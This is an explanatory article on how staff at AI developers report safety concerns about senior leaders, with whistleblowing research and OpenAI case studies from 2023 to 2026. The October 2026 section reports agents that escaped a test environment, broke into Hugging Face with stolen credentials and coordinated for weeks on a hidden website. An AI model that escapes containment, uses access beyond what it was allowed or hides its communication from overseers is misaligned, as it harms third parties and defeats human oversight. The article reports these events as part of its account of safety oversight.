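# Internal reporting of safety concerns about senior leaders at AI developers

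## Why concerns about a leader are harder to report

In internal reporting, staff tell someone inside their organisation about a problem they have seen. At a company that develops advanced AI models, the problem might be a skipped safety test, a worrying result that never reached the board, or a model sold in breach of the company's own rules. Staff usually learn of such problems before regulators or the public do, because the models and test results stay inside the company until release. Most reports are about a colleague or a process, and a manager can deal with them. A concern about a leader is a report that a chief executive, founder or other senior figure has caused, hidden or refused to deal with a safety problem, or has misled the people who oversee them. That person is senior to nearly everyone who would ordinarily receive the report.

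Researchers study such reports as a form of whistleblowing. *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), by the management scholars Near and Miceli, gives the usual definition: current or former members of an organisation disclose illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under their employer's control to someone who may be able to act. This covers reports to an internal ombudsman as well as to a newspaper, although some scholars of the time counted only reports made outside the organisation. Near and Miceli added that whistleblowers lack the authority to stop the practice themselves, so they have to persuade someone who has it.

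### The stages of a report

Near and Miceli described whistleblowing as four decisions. The observer decides whether an activity is wrong and then whether to report it; the organisation decides whether to stop the activity and then whether to punish the observer. Dividing the process into smaller stages helps show where a report gets stuck, and a chief executive can block every stage. Someone notices a problem, decides to speak and picks a channel, which is a defined way of making a report, such as a manager, a hotline or a regulator. The recipient, who is the person or body that first reads the report, decides what happens to it. Then an inquiry runs, and someone acts.

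People need information to notice a problem, and the chief executive controls much of it. An executive can limit who sees test results, or give the board one account of a decision and the staff another, so that neither group has reason to suspect anything. Near and Miceli argued that people are more likely to judge an activity wrongful when the evidence is unambiguous and the activity conflicts with the organisation's stated values. A chief executive can obscure both by approving an exception to a safety rule, which makes a breach look like a policy decision.

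People who do notice a problem then consider what happened to the last person who complained. Retaliation is any harm someone suffers for reporting, from dismissal to quiet exclusion from work, and a chief executive can inflict any of it.

Staff most often report concerns to their line manager. *Making Sense of Whistle-Blowing's Antecedents* (Vadera, Aguilera and Caza, 2009) cites a survey of US federal staff in which more than 78% of those who reported questionable activity told their immediate supervisor, and about 32% told both the supervisor and someone higher up. When a concern about the chief executive is reported this way, it moves up the hierarchy towards the person it is about. Hotlines have a similar weakness if the heads of the legal, compliance or personnel departments read the reports, because they normally answer to the chief executive. Staff can bypass the hierarchy by going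 to an independent director, a board member who is neither an executive nor otherwise tied to the company's management. They can also go to an ombuds office, an independent, impartial and confidential office that helps staff informally and runs no formal investigations, or outside the company to a regulator.

A recipient who works for the chief executive can show them the report, relabel it as a personal grievance or take no action. Companies try to prevent this with a recusal rule, which bars anyone named in a report from receiving it, steering the inquiry or deciding the outcome, but someone has to apply that rule to their own boss. During the inquiry, a chief executive may choose the law firm, narrow its brief or decide which documents it gets. The board normally has to act on a damning finding against a chief executive, but some of its members may owe their seats to that chief executive.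 A founder who holds most of the votes can replace the board.

### A decision rule

Whether anyone starts down this path depends on what they expect to find along it. Near and Miceli borrowed from expectancy theory, a psychological account of motivation in which people weigh outcomes by how likely and how desirable they seem. A simple version fits in one line. A person reports when

q × V > r × L + c

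where q is the chance that the report changes anything, V is what that change is worth to the person, r is the chance that someone identifies and punishes them, L is the loss they would then suffer, and c is the effort of reporting. The two chances are the person's own estimates, and these may be wrong.

In this example with invented figures, an engineer discovers that someone has hidden a failed safety test. She would pay $400,000 to have the matter put right and $10,000 to avoid the effort of reporting it, and losing her job would cost her $300,000. If a middle manager hid the test, she estimates a 50% chance that reporting will succeed and a 10% chance that she will be punished. If the chief executive hid it, she estimates a 10% chance of success and a 50% chance of punishment.

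She could lose more if she also holds company shares. Technology companies often pay staff partly in shares that vest, meaning the employee comes to own them in instalments over several years. An employee who leaves early usually forfeits the remainder. With $1.5 million of unvested shares, her possible loss rises from $300,000 to $1.8 million.

| | Middle manager (q = 0.5, r = 0.1) | Chief executive (q = 0.1, r = 0.5) |
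|---|---|---|
| Expected gain, q × V | $200,000 | $40,000 |
| Expected cost without shares | $40,000 | $160,000 |
| Expected cost with shares | $190,000 | $910,000 |
| Smallest V at which she reports, without shares | $80,000 | $1.6 million |
| Smallest V at which she reports, with shares | $380,000 | $9.1 million |

She reports the manager whether or not she has shares, though only narrowly if she does, and she never reports the chief executive. The last two rows rearrange the rule so that she reports when V exceeds (r × L + c) / q. When the concern is about someone powerful, the numerator is larger and the denominator is smaller, so the two effects multiply. Replacing the manager with the chief executive makes the V required for her to report 20 times as high without shares and about 24 times as high with them.

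A report about a senior leader is likely to have less chance of success than other reports and more chance of getting its author punished. The people who would have to act on it depend on that leader. A chief executive can also order a search for the author and influence anyone's pay or projects. Because few people know what happens near the top, the details of a report may reveal who wrote it.

The possible loss is also unusually large in AI. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) point out that staff at leading developers would risk lucrative careers. They cite a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. They also note that the industry is tight-knit, so reporting a concern could hurt staff socially as well.

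With the shares in place, the engineer would not report the chief executive even if a remedy were certain, because the remedy is worth $400,000 to her and the expected cost of reporting is $910,000. Better protection alone would have to be nearly perfect to persuade her, since with the chance of success (q) at 10%, her chance of punishment must fall below about 1.7%. If the company could restore q to 50%, she would report at a chance of punishment just under 10.6%.

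There is some evidence that q matters more than r. Near and Miceli cite a 1981 survey by the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which oversees federal employment rules. Of 12,000 randomly selected federal employees, 65% responded. About 80% of respondents named the prospect of the report having an effect as one of their two most important motives, and about 40% named protection from retaliation. Near and Miceli suggested that people may report only if they expect it to have an effect. The rule implies the same, since its left side is zero when q = 0, so protection alone produces no reports. Employees have both doubts about reporting to regulators as well. *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) describes them as unsure that an agency will investigate and afraid of what their employer will do.

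The evidence on the loss L is closer to a natural experiment. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) used large increases in US unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. Workplace safety complaints to the regulator rose, as did violations and penalties, so it is unlikely that most of the extra complaints were baseless. The effect was concentrated in firms where retaliation was more likely.

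Shares can also discourage people from reporting, because a successful report may lower the share price and so reduce V. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, found that firms granted ordinary staff more stock options while misreporting their finances. Posner (2016) described the sample as 784 shareholder lawsuits at 663 companies between 1996 and 2011. During the violation, violating firms with a whistleblower granted options over an average of 1.37% of their shares, compared with 2.44% at those without one. The researchers called this evidence circumstantial because they could not observe why anyone spoke up or kept quiet. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* contains a counterargument, that long-term shareholders want someone to stop a fraud before it grows. This argument is strongest for people who expect to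 keep their shares after speaking up.

### Silence and rank

In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees from consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and other industries, all recruited from part-time MBA classes. Thirty-four of them (85%) had at least once felt unable to raise an issue with a boss that they thought was important. The most common issue they felt unable to raise was the competence or performance of a colleague or superior, which 37.5% mentioned, while 20% mentioned ethics or fairness.

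When asked why they stayed silent, 30% of participants said they feared a label such as "troublemaker", 27.5% feared damaging relationships they depended on, 25% thought speaking up would be futile, and 22.5% feared retaliation such as losing a job or a promotion. Many gave several reasons. L therefore has to include standing among colleagues as well as pay. The sample was small and came from a single university, and few of the concerns withheld were as serious as a safety risk, so the results are more useful for identifying motives than for estimating how common they are at AI companies.

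Of the 34 who had kept quiet, 26 believed that colleagues knew of the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. Morrison and Milliken's *Sounds of Silence* retells the story of the emperor's new clothes with a chief executive as the emperor. The staff all see the problem and discuss it in private, but nobody raises it. Shared knowledge makes it harder to identify who wrote a report, but it also tempts each person to wait for somebody else to write one.

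Milliken and colleagues likened the choice to stay silent to a calculation of expected utility, but added that frightened people may overestimate the danger because they recall frightening examples more easily. People also learn from stories. Several interviewees had never suffered for speaking up but had watched somebody else suffer for it.

*Speaking Up to Higher-Ups* (2010), by James Detert and Linda Treviño, examined how leaders at different ranks shaped people's beliefs about speaking up. It drew on 89 interviews in two manufacturing and two research units of one high-tech multinational. Interviewees named "skip-level" leaders, those two to five levels above them, as reasons to think speaking up was risky or futile nearly as often as they named their immediate bosses.

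People's reasons for staying silent depended on how senior the leader was, according to Psych Safety's summary of *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*. With direct supervisors, whom people thought were unable to act, a sense of futility outweighed fear by about 1.8 to 1. With more senior leaders, fear outweighed futility, and people who did expect nothing to happen thought the leader was uninterested. Much of the fear came from habitual deference to authority and had little to do with anything the particular leader had done, so even a well-meaning chief executive who has never punished anyone may inspire silence. Formal channels could increase the fear by suggesting that speaking up was dangerous, and one interviewee questioned an ombudsman's independence by asking who paid their salary.

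A reporter's own rank also matters. Vadera and colleagues found that people who report wrongdoing tend to hold higher posts than people who see it and stay silent, although several studies found no such link. Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan ran a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers. Their main result, according to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up*, was that a sense of powerlessness is one of the root causes of silence.

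### Retaliation

Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples totaling 18,781 people. They concluded that features of the setting might be the best predictors of retaliation. This is mildly encouraging, because a company can change its setting more easily than its employees' characters. They also found that personal traits, context and the type of wrongdoing were more strongly related to people's stated intention to report than to actual reporting. If 90% of staff say in a survey that they would report a dangerous decision by the chief executive, that is weak evidence that they would do so.

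Beri and Baker assembled 30 whistleblowing cases from 1978 to 2020 across 15 industries, sampled at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers. Where facts were missing, they give a range whose lower figure counts only known cases. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, including 20–30% who unjustly lost their jobs, and 43–57% had their careers harmed. Half of the first reports went to someone inside the organisation, but by the last report at least 83% had gone outside.

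The two lists include only people whose reports succeeded well enough to make them known, so they cannot show what share of witnesses report concerns or why some do and others stay silent. Beri and Baker acknowledge this and warn in particular against generalising from the 13% who sought anonymity, since anonymous whistleblowers seldom become famous.

In *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, a larger study, Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos covered only people who had sued under the False Claims Act, a US law that lets private individuals bring cases over fraud against the government. They tracked up to 1,168 of these whistleblowers, who said their employers fired them in more than a third of cases, left them alone in 21%, and opened an internal investigation in 6%. The whistleblowers' incomes, which the researchers estimated partly from the neighbourhoods where they lived, were 7.3–8.6% lower than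 those of similar colleagues one, five and ten years later. Rank-and-file employees bore most of this loss, while middle and upper managers lost little.

Both studies probably overstate the danger of an ordinary internal report, because a complaint that a manager settles in a week never reaches a court or a list of famous cases. They may be more accurate for a concern about a chief executive, which is far less likely to be settled that way. The evidence is still thin. In *What Happens After Whistleblowing?*, Edirisinghe, Vleugels and colleagues (2025) found only 34 studies in ranked journals on what follows a report, 26 of them with American participants.

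### Anonymous and confidential reports

The most direct way to lower r is to hide the reporter's identity. In an anonymous report, even the recipient doesn't know who the reporter is, while in a confidential report the recipient knows but promises not to reveal the name.

Anonymity removes the need to trust the recipient, but it lowers q somewhat. An investigator who cannot question the author may have to drop a vague allegation, and Near and Miceli noted that anonymity can affect how credible a complaint seems. Anonymity is also harder to keep near the top of a company. If four people attended a meeting, an unsigned account of it has four possible authors. Of the four whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample who sought anonymity, two later lost it.

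A confidential report allows follow-up questions and lets the recipient judge what the reporter was in a position to know. The reporter's protection then depends on whether the recipient can withhold the name when the chief executive asks for it. Some people prefer to be named, because open retaliation against a known whistleblower is easier to prove. An escrow holds a report unread until a set condition is met, usually a second report about the same person, so that nobody has to come forward alone.

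### Counting reports and judging channels

Companies often publish how many reports they receive, but that number depends on both how many problems occur and what share of them staff report. Twenty reports in a year could mean 40 problems of which staff reported half, or 200 of which they reported a tenth. If the count doubles after a new hotline opens, the company may have become more dangerous or its staff more trusting. Distinguishing these explanations requires the capture rate, which is the share of real events, counted by an independent method, that the reporting system recorded. Researchers have measured capture rates in hospitals, but company hotline statistics rarely include them.

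It is harder to tell whether a reporting channel works for concerns about leaders, because the events that staff should report are rare. If there is a 20% chance in any year that a chief executive does something staff ought to report, a perfect channel would receive no reports about the chief executive in 80% of years. A channel that caught only a tenth of such events would receive none in 98% of years. A year without a complaint about the chief executive is therefore almost no evidence that the channel works.

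Three tests are better than a raw count of reports for judging a reporting channel. The first is uptake, meaning how much people with something to report use the channel, and in particular whether they use it to report senior people. The second is gaming, meaning whether people use or run the channel for something other than its purpose. An employee who expects dismissal may file a complaint to gain legal protection, a manager may steer reports into a category that nobody investigates, and a company may keep a hotline mainly to show to regulators. The third is protection, meaning what happens to people after they report, including gradual losses of work and standing that fall short of dismissal. Doing better on one test can mean doing worse on another. Full anonymity protects malicious reporters as well as honest ones, while requiring signed, documented complaints keeps out some false reports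 but also many true ones about people whom the staff fear.

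## OpenAI, 2023 and 2024: executives take concerns about the chief executive to the board

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023 and took him back within five days. The directors who dismissed him sat on the board of a nonprofit that controlled the company, and their duty was to the nonprofit's mission of developing AI for the benefit of humanity. No founder or investor had the votes to overrule them. Concerns about Altman had therefore reached people with full authority to act on them, but the directors could not make his dismissal last.

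Most of the evidence comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and later started a competitor. Musk accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning the charitable mission to enrich insiders. After a three-week trial in 2026, an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The claims concerned the company's charitable purpose, so the verdict did not settle whether Altman had misled his directors. Two of the main witnesses, Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, had founded their own AI companies by the time they testified. But Sutskever still owned OpenAI shares and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers, so he had reasons not to damage it.

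### How the concerns reached the directors

In autumn 2023 the board had six members. Three of them, Altman, Brockman and chief scientist Sutskever, worked at OpenAI. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an academic; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, but he would not call this planning because removal had not seemed feasible. He was waiting until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. After several directors left in quick succession, Sutskever and the three independent directors made up a majority of the six-member board. In the decision rule's terms, he waited while q, the chance that a report would change anything, was close to zero.

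Sutskever began by talking to the independent directors, although he had not often dealt with Toner or McCauley that year. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. He responded with a 52-page memo, which he opened by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He wrote a similar memo about Brockman. At the trial, Sutskever said he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He also said he and Murati, then the chief technology officer, had long discussed removing Altman.

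Murati supplied most, perhaps all, of the screenshots, which included her own review of Altman and texts between Altman and Brockman. In one section of the memo, Sutskever alleged that Altman had lied to Murati about a lawyer's view of the Deployment Safety Board, an internal body that reviewed models before release. Another section, headed "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback", described meetings between her and Altman that the head of personnel had attended. Murati had apparently tried the most ordinary channel, telling her boss what she thought of his conduct. Sutskever alleged that Altman retaliated, but did not check this with the head of personnel.

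Sutskever sent the memo to the three independent directors as a disappearing email because he was worried about leaks. His report was confidential rather than anonymous, and he kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". In effect, Sutskever improvised a recusal rule that OpenAI's own procedures might have supplied.

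McCauley testified that the board had its own "buckets of concerns", including complaints from senior leaders, lies and resistance to oversight, and that it doubted whether it could trust what Altman said (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Toner said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had expressed extreme concern about the lack of communication over that release (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Keeping directors uninformed can be a safety problem even when the product is harmless, because they cannot question decisions they have not heard about.

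### Second-hand evidence

Sutskever checked little of what he passed on. He told OpenAI's lawyer under questioning that he had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the lawyer whose opinion Altman had allegedly misreported, or asked Brockman about a claim about Brockman's previous job. He said that checking had not occurred to him and that he had fully believed Murati. One passage, about Altman's departure from the startup investor Y Combinator, had come from another OpenAI executive through Murati. Sutskever had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to several named people, but he didn't know whether they had.

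The allegation about the safety board was worth following up. It concerned GPT-4 Turbo, and Sutskever conceded that he did not know whether the model had gone through the board's review. He said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge was in such matters. Murati knew first-hand what Altman had told her. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports her sworn testimony that Altman told her the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. When asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no". Interviews with Murati and Kwon in 2023 might have confirmed the allegation or exposed a misunderstanding.

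David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid as an expert on nonprofits, was asked to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none. He said that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinion depends on assumed facts that Musk's lawyers supplied, and Altman denies misleading anyone at the company.

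The people involved also had personal interests. Part of the memo concerned Sutskever's own treatment, including a complaint that Altman had told him and a colleague conflicting things about how the company would be run. In October 2023, Toner published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic, a rival developer. He thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported her leaving. A month later she was one of three people judging his report about Altman. These conflicts made it more important for someone outside the dispute to check the allegations, though they do not make the allegations false.

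### Why the decision did not hold

The directors dismissed Altman without commissioning such a check. They told the public that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Sutskever later called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience in board matters.

The directors had some reason to act in secret. If Sutskever was right that Altman could make the discussions disappear, questioning a dozen executives would have warned Altman and exposed Murati. A leak could also have given Altman time to win over a director or rally the staff. But because the directors consulted so few people, they did not know how others would react, and they had no independent findings to show anyone who doubted them. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

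The directors made Murati interim chief executive, but she quickly began trying to bring Altman back, so they replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. She testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors to justify their decision more fully. She also stood by her complaints about him, so she disagreed with the directors mainly about the remedy.

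Murati said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted. But Toner testified that Murati had been waiting to see which way events would go, without realising that she was deciding that. Both remarks appear in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's coverage. During his absence, Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she replied that they were very bad (Fortune, 2026).

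Altman's supporters soon won the argument inside the company. McCauley said the directors heard secondhand that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and describing an "evil coup". Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission, a view he firmly disagreed with. The directors also briefly discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed it, and practical obstacles ended the talks.

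Toner told the Wall Street Journal that December that the board had wanted to strengthen OpenAI. She also accused the company of using an "intimidation tactic" to make her reinstate Altman, according to Fortune (2023). If her account is right, people who received a report needed protection as well as the person who made it.

More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft, OpenAI's main commercial partner. Microsoft had proposed to take in Altman, Brockman and other staff, which made the threat much easier to carry out. According to a Slashdot summary of the journalist Karen Hao's account, some employees also feared losing a chance to sell shares worth millions of dollars. Some employees who had reported nothing thus had a financial reason to oppose the board's response to a report, whether or not the report was true.

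The letter is therefore weak evidence of what staff thought about the allegations, which most of them had never seen. Some may have signed out of loyalty, some to protect their shares, and others because the directors would not explain themselves.

Sutskever also gave way and, according to Hao, began pleading with the other directors to reconsider once OpenAI seemed likely to collapse. He publicly expressed regret for his part in the dismissal and voted to reinstate Altman. After Altman returned, Sutskever wrote that no sentence in any language could convey how happy he was (Mollman, 2023). He testified that he had not been worried about losing his shares, which were worth about $7 billion by May 2026. His lawyer would not let him say what he thought they were worth in 2023.

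Even without Sutskever, the three independent directors had enough votes to keep Altman out. They gave in because they risked controlling a company with almost no staff. A board's legal power to remove a chief executive is of limited use if employees can leave together and a large partner is ready to hire them.

### Altman's account and the WilmerHale review

At the trial, Altman called himself honest and trustworthy. He attributed his dismissal to "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" and said he had not been trying to deceive the board, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He also criticised how the directors had handled his removal, as ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported. The company's own review largely supported this criticism.

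A special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023 to examine the events around Altman's dismissal. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the findings, based on dozens of interviews and more than 30,000 documents. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, holding a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

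WilmerHale concluded that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust between the directors and Altman, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers. McCauley's testimony is consistent with this finding. She said the board doubted what Altman told it at a time when she expected the stakes for AI safety to rise. Such doubts can leave directors unable to oversee safety even if they do not believe that any particular product is dangerous.

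The review helps Altman less on the question of honesty. WilmerHale confirmed that the directors' public statement accurately recounted their reasons for removing Altman, including their view that he had not been candid. The summary contains no finding on whether he had lied to them or to Murati. OODA Loop (2024) reported that OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot see how WilmerHale weighed Murati's screenshots or whether it resolved the dispute about the safety board.

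The new board's ties to OpenAI are another reason for caution. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* noted that Quora sold chatbots that relied partly on OpenAI's technology, as did Sierra, a startup belonging to the new chair, Bret Taylor. Sutskever, though he had lost the dispute, said he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or of Larry Summers, another new director, but he felt too far removed from the review to judge its integrity.

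When it announced the findings, the board expressed full confidence in Altman and returned him to his board seat. It also announced a hotline for anonymous reports from employees and contractors. OpenAI did not say in the announcement who would read the reports, or whether a report about Altman would be kept from him. It has since published a more detailed policy on raising concerns.

### Senior insiders and formal channels

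In 2023 OpenAI already had a personnel department, a safety board for new models and a board of directors that could dismiss the chief executive. Murati's feedback to Altman involved the head of personnel. Sutskever went to the directors, but through private conversations and a memo he had to devise himself. Zilis testified that she had raised concerns about Altman internally in "a couple of instances". Senior people were therefore willing to report him, at least to someone they thought might act.

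An anonymous hotline would probably not have helped Sutskever much. He could already reach every independent director, and his memo might have identified him anyway, since few people could have written one based on Murati's private messages. The directors needed a way to investigate his report without alerting Altman or relying on Sutskever's word alone. A hotline is more useful to an engineer who has never met a director, if its reports go to someone independent of the chief executive.

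Executives can see decisions that junior staff never hear about, and they often have enough standing to make directors listen. Dey and colleagues found that they also tend to lose less income by reporting, and both Sutskever and Murati later founded companies. But executives compete with one another for authority, and a report about the chief executive may also help its author win an argument. Executives are also hard to replace, so a company may suffer if they change sides during the dispute.

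OpenAI does not appear to have dismissed Sutskever or Murati for their part in the affair. Sutskever left in 2024, saying his new vision better suited a new company, and Murati left later that year. The directors who received their concerns fared worse. Toner and McCauley resigned from the board when Altman returned, and D'Angelo was the only director from before Altman's dismissal to stay. Rosie Campbell, who then worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. In the most visible precedent for junior employees deciding whether to report a concern about Altman, most of the directors who acted on such a concern lost their seats.

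### The exit agreements

In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements that barred them for life from criticising the company. The agreements also barred them from disclosing that the restriction existed. People who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity.

Under these terms, the engineer in the earlier example could lose even her vested shares if she criticised the company after leaving or refused to promise silence. Because a public critic normally gives her name, the chance of being identified (part of r) would be close to 1. The agreements pressed former employees to stay quiet, although they were otherwise freer to speak because Altman no longer controlled their work or promotion. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign. He said he expected to give up equity worth about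 85% of his family's net worth.

Altman replied on social media that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision but should have. Vox then published company documents bearing his signature that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity. His signature does not establish that he had read or understood the relevant clauses. OpenAI apologised, said it would not cancel vested equity, and released former employees from their promise not to criticise the company, except where the promise was mutual.

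Altman's statement that OpenAI never took back any equity is a weak defence of the agreements, because the threat alone could frighten people into signing and staying quiet. Nobody has counted how many former employees kept a safety concern to themselves for this reason.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI developers published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. An executive could mislead a board about a dangerous model without clearly breaking a law.

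They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits.
- They would provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- They would support a culture of open criticism in which staff could raise such concerns publicly, as long as they protected trade secrets.
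- They would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

OpenAI had already begun to meet the first request by withdrawing the exit terms. The second request went well beyond the company's hotline, which OpenAI had announced only for employees and contractors. A chief executive would also find it harder to suppress a report sent to several bodies at once, because he would have to influence a regulator and an outside organisation as well as his own board.

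The request about confidential information is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee who decides too soon that other processes have failed might reveal commercial secrets or details that help people misuse a model. The signatories partly addressed this by saying that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process, once one existed. But if employees had no protection for going public as a last resort, a company could leave their reports unanswered. The dispute over retaliation continued, and CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* covers researchers who said their dismissal in 2026 would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns.

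In response to the letter, OpenAI pointed to its anonymous hotline and its Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors and company safety leaders. Until September 2024, employees who took a concern about Altman to the committee would have been reporting it to a body that included him.

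## OpenAI, October 2026: three safety researchers are dismissed

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The three called this a pretext and said OpenAI was punishing them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. Their concerns were about how well OpenAI could monitor its models and how much it let outsiders see, and senior leaders make the final decisions on both.

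### From the Hugging Face breach to the dismissals

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that work on tasks for long periods without supervision) escaped from a testing environment. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code, to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible. Rep. Casar's office (2026) complained in a letter to Altman on 10 August that the company had failed to detect the incident for several days.

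Months earlier, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account is third-hand. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which members of Congress repeated a New York Times report. If the account is accurate, the warning went through the ordinary channel to people who also cared about the release schedule and could reject it themselves. To pursue it further, the two employees would have had to report a concern about a leader.

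After the breach, OpenAI let two outside AI safety organisations examine internal records: METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, and Redwood Research. They had six days of access, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*. Korbak was the technical contact for their inquiry, and Balesni also worked on it. METR published a detailed report in late August.

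US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman on 9 September about press reports that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the inquiry and supplied data on only one week of the agents' activity. Other researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, where the agents had communicated with one another for weeks. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had known about the site by June. Blumenthal also asked when the board's Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches.

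Blumenthal's letter also criticised the release on 3 September of GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI described as "less monitorable" than earlier ones. This means that people find it harder to spot misbehaviour by following the model's reasoning. As a source for this, he cited a post on X by Korbak, who still worked at OpenAI.

On 12 September, Altman called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. On 29 September, Brockman signed a White House accord that committed OpenAI to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. OpenAI dismissed the three researchers two days later, according to the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026). Its three authors include people who help AI whistleblowers.

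The researchers published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups on 8 October. They urged the company to keep its models monitorable, keep its promise to host outside auditors and let its safety staff talk openly with researchers elsewhere. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR. OpenAI replied the next day that it agreed with their recommendations and was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026).

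On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They sent 11 sets of questions and requested answers by 13 November. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, including staff who had spoken to safety groups or oversight bodies. California's attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection and competition regulator, had already opened inquiries involving OpenAI, but these concerned security incidents and safety practices, not the dismissals.

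### Two accounts of each dismissal

Balesni had worked with OpenAI's executives and board on a commitment between companies to keep AI reasoning understandable to people. He said OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied doing. The researchers' letter said he was careful to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

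Korbak said OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. By his account, OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but did not say which messages it objected to and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

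Wang, a programme manager on the safety team, said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and that the IT department did not remove it when she asked. According to Koch, she said she opened an email by accident and disclosed this within minutes. An accident and deliberate snooping could leave similar access records, so it matters how many messages she opened, when she reported it and whether she had asked IT to remove her access.

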